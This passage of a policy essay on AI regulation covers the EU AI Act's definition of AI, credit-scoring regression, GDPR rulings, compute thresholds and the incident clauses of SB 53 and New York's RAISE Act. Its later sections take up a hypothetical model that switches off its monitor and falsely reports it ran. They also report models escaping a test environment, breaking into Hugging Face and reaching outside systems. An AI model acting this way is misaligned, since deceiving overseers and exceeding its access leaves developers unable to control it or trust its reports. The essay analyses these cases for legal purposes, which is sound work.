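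Supporters can reply that the definition is only the first filter. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the heaviest duties depend on use. Article 6(3) also exempts many systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

This reply weakens the case for a narrow definition. A word processor would carry almost no duties under the Act even if it counted as AI. Narrowing the definition mainly affects software in the listed uses, such as policing, hiring and welfare, where a crude program can do as much harm as a sophisticated one. The Netherlands had worried that a broad definition combined with broad high-risk categories would burden low-risk systems, but Article 6(3) deals with much of that problem.

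The best remaining argument for the first filter is that simple rules are easier to check without a special law. A person refused a benefit can ask which rule the program applied, and a judge can read it. Data protection and administrative law also apply to software outside the Act. These protections help if someone can find the mistake, but that is difficult in millions of lines of old code.

### What changed in 2026

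The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment does not change the definition of AI in Article 3(1) (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

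The Omnibus did narrow the definition of a "safety component". AI in a regulated product, such as a machine, can be high-risk if it performs a safety function. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers made the change because the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, and the maker determines that purpose.

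Like the SAE levels for cars, the definition of a safety component depends on what the maker intends, but under the Omnibus a component also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker of a factory robot could describe some software as a way to save energy, but the software would still be a safety component if a fault could make the robot's arm hit a worker.

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without being seriously modified. It depends far more on what a system can do than on how it works, although the system must still be an AI system under Article 3(1).

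The Act separately requires the Commission to issue guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Those guidelines cannot change the definition of an AI system, because a program has to meet that definition before it can be high-risk under the Act.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 10, on data quality, but kept a separate rule for high-risk AI systems that do not involve "the training of AI models". Lawmakers would have no reason to keep that rule if they thought every AI system had to learn from data. This supports the Commission's inclusion of search methods in paragraph 39, and makes it harder to exclude a program, such as one that plays chess, merely because people wrote its rules of thumb.

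## Credit scoring: whether a statistical formula counts as AI

The EU AI Act classifies software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score as high-risk. Many lenders calculate those scores with logistic regression, and banks read paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines as excluding that method from the Act's definition of AI. If the banks are right, the Act doesn't cover many of the systems used for credit scoring.

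For a consumer lender, almost the only way to avoid the Act's high-risk rules is to show that its scoring software doesn't meet the definition of AI. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out that this exemption never applies to software that profiles people, as credit scoring does. Fraud detection has its own exception, which the Commission reads narrowly. According to the law firm William Fry, software that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk even if it also has other functions.

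### One scorecard, two applicants

Logistic regression calculates an applicant's probability of default like this:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, each *w* is the weight of that fact, and *b* is a starting value. The result lies between 0 and 1, however large or small *z* is. People choose the form of the equation, and a computer finds the weights that best fit what past borrowers did.

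Lenders usually convert the equation into a scorecard. Poretschkin built two from the records of 150,000 borrowers, released for a data-science competition, and counted a borrower as defaulting if a payment was more than 90 days late. Building a scorecard starts with sorting each fact about a borrower into bins, such as a monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000. Each bin gets a "weight of evidence", the natural logarithm of a ratio: the share of good payers who fall in the bin divided by the share of defaulters who do. The figure is −0.882 for people with one payment 30 to 59 days late, because defaulters are about 2.4 times as likely as good payers to fall in that bin. The regression then weights these figures, and the results are scaled into points so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment.

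Suppose Anna and Ben apply for a loan, and the lender uses the scorecard whose bins Poretschkin chose by hand.

| Fact | Anna | Points | Ben | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,000 | −2 | 8,000 | 2 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 20% | 16 | 70% | −15 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | 0 | 8 | 1 | −14 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
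| Mortgages and other property loans | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 34 | | −15 |

With a base of 600, Anna scores 634 and Ben scores 585, although Ben earns twice as much. The 49-point gap means her odds of repaying are about 5.5 times his (2^(49/20)). About 6.7% of the borrowers in the training data defaulted. If a score of 600 corresponds to that average risk, *z* is about −3.8 for Anna and −2.1 for Ben, so her chance of default is about 2% and his is about 11%.

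Anyone with the scorecard can check Ben's credit score by hand, and few people would call the calculation artificial intelligence. But a computer, not a person, worked out from the data that one late payment should lower his score by 14 points.

### Five levels of inference

Poretschkin's five-level framework is meant to organise the question of how much of a system the data must determine before the system "infers".

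| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people specify every step | A rule that rejects anyone under 18 |
| 1 | The numbers in an equation whose form people have fixed | Logistic regression on variables that people chose |
| 2 | Which option to use from a list that people drew up | Automatic choice of variables |
| 3 | The structure itself | A decision tree, which builds its own rules (3a), or a comparison with the most similar past cases (3b) |
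| 4 | The features the system uses to represent its inputs | Neural networks, including language models |

A system takes the level of its highest component. Anna and Ben's scorecard is at Level 1 because people chose the variables and bins, and only the weights came from the data.

Poretschkin automated more of the work on the other scorecard. A decision tree made the bins by trying possible cut points in each variable, keeping the one that best separated defaulters from good payers, and repeating this within each part. People had set some limits, such as a minimum of 5% of the borrowers in every bin, but nobody had listed the possible bins beforehand, so this step is at Level 3a. Another program then added variables one at a time, choosing whichever improved the predictions most, until the gain became too small. On its own, this step would be at Level 2. The last step was still logistic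 regression, so an inspector who looked only at the final formula would wrongly put the whole system at Level 1.

The two scorecards are hard to tell apart in use. They share five of their six variables and have identical bins for late payments. The automated one replaces property loans with the share of income that goes on debts and living costs. If that share is 30% for both applicants, Anna scores 631 on it and Ben 592. Either scorecard correctly ranks a random defaulter against a random good payer about 85% of the time. The automated scorecard does slightly better, at 0.374 against 0.360, on a measure that gives more weight to finding defaulters. A lender that wanted to stay at Level 1 would lose very little accuracy.

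The scorecards also differ less than their levels suggest. To choose bins "by hand", Poretschkin looked at tables of the default rate in each bin and moved the cut points until the bins predicted default better. A decision tree does much the same thing faster. The framework puts the manual version at Level 0 because human reasoning fixed the structure, but that reasoning relied on the same data. Under the framework, a person who merges two of the tree's bins leaves the system at Level 3a, while one who sets entirely new cut points removes the inference. So a lender could remove the inference by running the tree, looking at the result and typing in rounder numbers. The levels would still help an inspector with access to the development records know which steps to ask about.

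### What paragraph 42 excludes

Poretschkin is confident that Level 0 is outside the Act and that Levels 3 and 4 are inside it, but the framework doesn't settle the dispute over Levels 1 and 2. EU governments listed logistic regression as a machine learning technique in a 2022 compromise draft, but the final Act has no such list.

The Commission's departments disagreed about whether logistic regression counts as AI. On February 5, 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that this dispute had delayed the guidelines. They came out the next day. In *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the financial sector, especially banks, had requested the exclusion of logistic regression.

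Paragraph 42 does not clearly give the banks what they asked for. It excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, the paragraph excludes systems that speed up regression, not regression itself. But the European Commission then says that "those models" can infer without going beyond basic data processing, which makes more sense if the models are the regressions. Poretschkin notes that fitting a regression is itself a kind of optimisation, though a scorecard doesn't accelerate or approximate anything.

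The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, took the literal view the day after publication. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies on paragraph 45, which contrasts software that adjusts itself to run more efficiently with software that adjusts its "decision making models". Only the first kind is excluded, and the ICCL argues that regression used to make decisions about people belongs to the second. A lender can object that a finished scorecard doesn't adjust anything. The ICCL then has to count the original fitting of the weights as an adjustment. That reading is possible, because the Commission thinks inference happens mainly while developers build a system, but it stretches the meaning of "adjust".

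The ICCL's other argument is better. Under Recital 12, learning alone is enough to take a system beyond basic data processing, and finding weights from the records of past borrowers is learning in the ordinary technical sense. A scorecard learns from borrowers labelled as good payers or defaulters, just as the Commission's spam filter learns from labelled emails, and some spam filters use logistic regression too. It is hard to see why the same mathematics should count as AI for sorting emails but not loan applicants. The legal commentary *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) found no "obvious underlying logic" in the Commission's choice of examples.

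### The case for leaving regression out

Financial companies have not been confident that the exclusion will last. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee, writing on behalf of about 2,500 banks and insurers, warned in *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* of "indications" that the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, might be reconsidering it. The committee does not describe them. It also says that some national supervisors have had trouble interpreting the guidelines. Germany's association of actuaries, the DAV, followed in June. Both bodies want the Commission to confirm that regression is not AI at all.

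The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) proposed taking credit scoring off the high-risk list where systems "rely solely on linear or logistic regressions under human supervision". The proposed text still calls these "AI systems", so it would change the duties that apply to them without settling the dispute over the definition. (The ECB's explanatory note also mentions decision trees, which the proposed text leaves out and which Poretschkin puts at Level 3.) In April, EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, made a similar request for generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) reports EIOPA's argument that insurers have used such models since the 1980s and that the models are not autonomous. The Actuarial Association of Europe supported the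 request (AAE, 2026).

The best argument for all these proposals is that people can trace what a regression does. DAV (2026) gives the example of a car insurance formula in which each extra year of the driver's age multiplies the expected number of claims by e^(−0.025), a fall of about 2.5%. An actuary can read that effect off the equation, check whether it is plausible and correct it. A neural network has no single number that shows the effect of age. The DAV also plots a neural network's uneven predictions beside the formula's smooth ones, but it made up the data, so the comparison is weak evidence about real networks. Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence from American mortgages. They found that machine learning predicted default slightly better overall than logistic regression, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit.

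A readable formula can still be a bad one, as Epic's sepsis alarm showed. In Poretschkin's hand-built scorecard, an applicant who leaves the income box blank gets 2 points, while Anna, who reports an income of 4,000, loses 2. The data support this, because borrowers with no recorded income defaulted less often than average, but applicants who learn of it have a reason to leave the box blank. Traceability makes this problem easy to find but does not oblige anyone to look for it. The Act's duties on testing and documentation are meant to do that.

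Banks reply that they already have to check their models. Independent staff validate each one, compare its predictions with later defaults, and keep records that a supervisor can inspect. But a banking supervisor mainly wants to know whether the bank will stay solvent. A bank whose scorecard rejects reliable applicants loses some business but is not endangered. The ECB writes that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review compliance with the AI Act, because their mandate and priorities are different. Many scores also come from credit bureaus, which are not banks.

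The complaint about double regulation has more substance. Banks use one set of models to calculate how much capital they need and another to score customers, and EU banking law requires the capital models to play an essential part in approving loans. The ECB fears that two authorities could examine these closely linked models at different times and give conflicting instructions. The Act partly addresses this by treating banks as complying with some of its duties if they meet similar ones in financial law. The remaining risk is a good reason for the authorities to coordinate, and the ECB asked for the power to share information with those that enforce the Act. But it is a weak reason to exclude regression in particular, since a bank that scored customers with a neural network would face the same two authorities.

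The DAV also makes a purely legal argument that generalised linear models lack three elements of the Act's definition: autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. On the Commission's reading, only inference matters. The DAV argues that these models don't infer because their equation fixes every possible output in advance and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An ordinary neural network does the same once trained, but its equation is too long for anyone to read. So the legal argument still depends on readability, which Article 3(1) doesn't mention.

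The DAV's warning about incentives is more persuasive. If simple and opaque models carry the same duties, companies lose one reason to prefer the simple ones. During the negotiations, Daniel Leufer had worried about the reverse, that companies would pick a technique to escape the Act. Both effects come from making many duties depend on technique. Lighter duties for models that people can read would keep some of the incentive the DAV values, and lenders would still have to test whether their scores were accurate and fair.

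The German banks accept that regression can form part of an AI system if other methods shape its decisions, for instance by generating or selecting variables in a way that matters to the result and that fixed rules don't fully determine. Poretschkin's automated scorecard probably meets that test, because a decision tree made its bins. Poretschkin also reports that lenders often automate at least part of their binning. If so, the banks' own test would bring many ordinary scorecards under the Act, which the banks may not have intended.

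### The position in late 2026

The EU had a chance to settle the matter in the Digital Omnibus and did not take it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, left the entry on credit scoring as it was, so the ECB's exemption failed. Two days later EIOPA wrote to the Commission again, in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). (GAMs, generalised additive models, are a more flexible relative that can fit curves.)

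The industry's remaining hope is guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the high-risk list. According to DLA Piper's summary for lenders, creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score is a number that represents it. The list's credit entry covers mortgages and ordinary loans, but not premium credit cards or special loans for purposes such as leisure. It normally excludes models that only calculate a bank's capital. But DLA Piper writes that financial companies often find it difficult to decide whether their software is an AI system at all, a question that comes before classification. Insurers are also waiting for the final version, which Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, expects to decide whether the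 Act covers their pricing models for life and health insurance. There is no formal timetable for adopting it, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and it will not bind the courts.

Lenders can therefore cite one ambiguous sentence in their favour, but it comes from guidelines that a court could disregard. They also have until December 2027 before the high-risk duties start, and private companies' systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could start using a new scorecard, or even a neural network, in November 2027 and keep it for years without taking on the duties. It is unclear from the amended Act whether recalculating the weights from newer data would count as a significant change.

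### The same score under data protection law

An applicant in Europe has rights over a credit score whether or not the formula behind it counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction covers a formula from the 1980s as well as a language model.

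The leading case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, calling the weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a probability and the lender made the decision. Tesla and the makers of medical software make a similar argument about the people who use their products.

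In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human review.

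The Court did not need to ask whether SCHUFA's formula learned, reasoned or inferred. Both of Poretschkin's scorecards would fall under Article 22 if lenders relied on them in the same way, although one is Level 1 and the other Level 3a. This test has its own weakness, because lenders can change how they use a score. A bank might have an employee look at each file and then argue that the score was only one factor. A regulator could check that claim by counting how often the employee departs from the score.

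A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit inadequate. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held in C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

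A scorecard makes such an explanation easy. The lender could tell Ben that he would have 22 more points without the late payment, and another 31 if he used 20% of his credit limits instead of 70%. Together, these changes would raise his score to 638, above Anna's. The late payment and high credit use are also the real reasons for his score, whereas the reasons a language model gives may leave out what influenced it, as the experiments with medical questions showed. So the industry is right that regression is unusually easy to explain. But this doesn't help applicants until somebody makes the company explain, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret.

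The GDPR covers the score because of its effect on the applicant, who can then demand evidence about how the software works. Most of these rights help one person at a time, after a refusal. The AI Act would require the company to test the scorecard before using it on anyone. Ben could use his rights to find out how much the late payment lowered his score, but he would have no reason to ask about people who left the income box blank.

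## General-purpose models: regulating by computing power or by capability

A credit score has one use, so a law can cover it by naming that use. Companies that make large language models don't know what their customers will ask for, and the same model may draft a contract or debug a power station's software. The EU, California and New York have therefore written rules for the models themselves. Each uses a test to identify the most capable models, and none of these tests depends on whether a model reasons.

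### The EU's test

The AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The definition is based on behaviour, so a stochastic parrot that could do enough tasks would meet it. Sun and colleagues describe a proposed way of applying the definition that looks for "quantitative and logical reasoning", but treats it as an ability that a model shows in its results.

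Because "significant generality" is vague, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models add a rough indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. A chess model trained with ten times that many operations doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess.

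All providers of general-purpose models must, for example, document their models and summarise the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

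The Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model has reached the threshold. It can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". To do so, the provider would have to identify dangerous things that other leading models can do and its own cannot. Arguing that the model only predicts the next word would not help, since every model in the group began as a next-word predictor.

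A *compute threshold* like this one is a mechanism-based rule, but the EU uses it only as evidence for a classification based on behaviour.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The bill's definition of an AI model borrows the OECD's wording about systems that "infer", but the word makes no practical difference here because the computing threshold already excludes conventional software such as payroll programs.

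SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model, so its duties don't apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may need to pass another law. Governor Gavin Newsom had raised the same problem when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations.

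Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced most of the act with text from California's law. The original covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the cost test and identifies "large" developers by their revenue instead of their computing costs.

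| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, which the provider can contest | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Can a regulator add a model below it? | Yes | No | No |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to believe it happened |
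| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also regularly give the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which matters because companies often use their strongest models for months before selling them. Illinois has also enacted a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

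### One model against the thresholds

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

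C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of the American one. The model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law, while its developer would have no duties under California's. Leading models have since grown, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ by mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran.

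### What the figure misses

Training computation doesn't measure how much computation a model uses to produce each answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test made of puzzles with coloured grids, and 87.5% when OpenAI ran it with about 172 times as much computation. A regulator counting training operations would have recorded the same number for both results.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation a given ability requires. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. With a little extra training, DeepSeek turned it into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a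 fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ about 27 months later.

Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, can save even more computation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition for American school students, close to R1's 79.8%. The same small model solved only 47% when it was trained by trial and error without R1's examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training on them once took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The AI Act also counts the computation used to generate training examples, but generating these would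 add even less.

New York's original Act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, but the amendments removed that clause. The clause would not have covered DeepSeek's small model anyway, because R1, the model it was distilled from, was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the fine-tuning cost far less than $5 million.

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for instance because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since less computation now produces the same ability, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because developers far behind the leaders will start to cross it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the official online edition of the law, still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in July 2026.

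### The case for counting operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, while accepting that computation is only a rough sign of danger. A developer has to reserve chips before training starts, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations it will use. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Their results also depend on the tester's questions, tools and effort, so a company that preferred not to find a dangerous ability could test badly.

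A computing-power threshold also leaves less room for dispute. Banks and regulators have disagreed for nearly two years about whether a scorecard infers, but Meta could not plausibly deny that a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵. Companies and regulators can still disagree about what to count, such as failed training runs, but a model far above the threshold will stay above it on any method of counting.

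SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider similar advantages when it reviews the law's definitions each year. The department should aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, but it can only make recommendations. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed that power.

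These arguments are convincing for the few companies at the frontier, because their newest models will be far above any of the thresholds. They are weaker for a company that follows a year or two behind, using better algorithms and training on answers from another company's model. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability, but computing power becomes a worse predictor as those methods spread. The EU's design handles this better than the American one because the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. That advantage depends on the Commission testing smaller models and being willing to designate them.

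### Deception and other mental words

A law that covers a model also has to describe what might go wrong, and legislators have done so using words for what people think and want. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The RAISE Act repeats this clause word for word.

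SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk partly by comparison with people. The definition covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". As with Widen and Koopman's computer driver, the comparison lets a court apply a familiar standard without deciding what the software is. The comparison fits less well here because murder and theft require a particular state of mind, while careless driving does not.

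The EU's rules use more of these words. In July 2025, the Commission's AI Office published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the Code, providers should consider a model's capabilities and its "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The propensities include deceiving people, seeking power, colluding with other models and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the duties that a person in a similar position would have. The capabilities include "self-reasoning", which covers a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it.

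"Propensity" is a careful choice of word because it doesn't imply desire. A car can tend to pull to the left without wanting to, and a mechanic can measure that tendency by driving it. The Code likewise treats power-seeking as a pattern that a provider should look for.

### Could a company argue that its model has no intentions?

Suppose a developer leaves a model running overnight to speed up some software, with a monitor recording every command. Partway through, the model switches the monitor off. The next day, it produces a report stating that the monitor ran all night. The developer doesn't report the incident, and the Attorney General sues. The developer's lawyer argues that deceiving means trying to make someone believe something false, that trying requires intentions, and that a language model has none. Searle would have agreed with this last claim.

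No court has ruled on the clause, but this argument would probably fail. "Deceptive" often describes things and practices regardless of intent. Under American consumer law, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer, even if the advertiser meant no harm. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* likewise reads the clause as covering "deceptive model behavior".

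The clause's subject is "a frontier model", so if no model can deceive, as the argument claims, no developer would ever have to report anything under it. Courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, and under SB 53 they should also interpret the statute liberally to achieve its purposes. European courts would probably reach the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of a different part of the Code, interprets it by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, which are the usual methods in EU law. The argument would be even harder for a company to make if its own published safety plan described how it tests models for deception.

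The lawyer would do better to argue that the model made a mistake. Perhaps it closed the monitor to free up memory, then filled in a standard report that always states that monitoring was on. The statement would still be false, but it would be hard to call it a deceptive *technique* or to claim that the model used it "to subvert" anything.

Investigators could test this explanation without settling whether models have intentions. They could run the same task many times, changing one thing at a time. If the model leaves the monitor on when there is plenty of memory, that supports the lawyer. If it switches the monitor off only when the monitor would block a shortcut, and reports the truth when nobody has forbidden the shortcut, the false statement serves to get around the control. Inspection evidence and the model's written reasoning might also help, though the medical experiments showed that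 written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer. The company owns all of this evidence and also decides whether it has "discovered" an incident. New York's deadline is harder to put off because it can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

Even if the company lost on deception, the clause has other limits. The model must deceive the developer, not just a customer, and must do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The incident must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company in the example could concede that its model deceived it and still argue that a switched-off monitor fell far short of that standard.

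### The rules in use in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake.

Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require an injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth requires deception. A model that escapes its developer's control through a hole in its test environment may not have misled anyone, so the law may not cover it. If the fourth clause covered any model that subverts its developer's controls, by deception or otherwise, nobody would need to argue about what counts as deception, though the developer could still dispute the level of risk. In August, OpenAI asked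 California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The EU had more power to respond. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it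 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company filed none about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a library of shared code, and that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for particular kinds of harm, but none of them fits the wiki incident, according to Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. Only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested any for these models by October, according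 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

In October the Commission announced that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, connects the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before selling them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not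 have to report future incidents.

A model can be far above every threshold and still cause an incident that its developer need not report, because nobody died, the model deceived no one or the company had not yet put it on sale. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to disclose. California's first review of its definitions is due by January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, but it covers only the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

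## Chatbot lawsuits: liability for output that nobody intended

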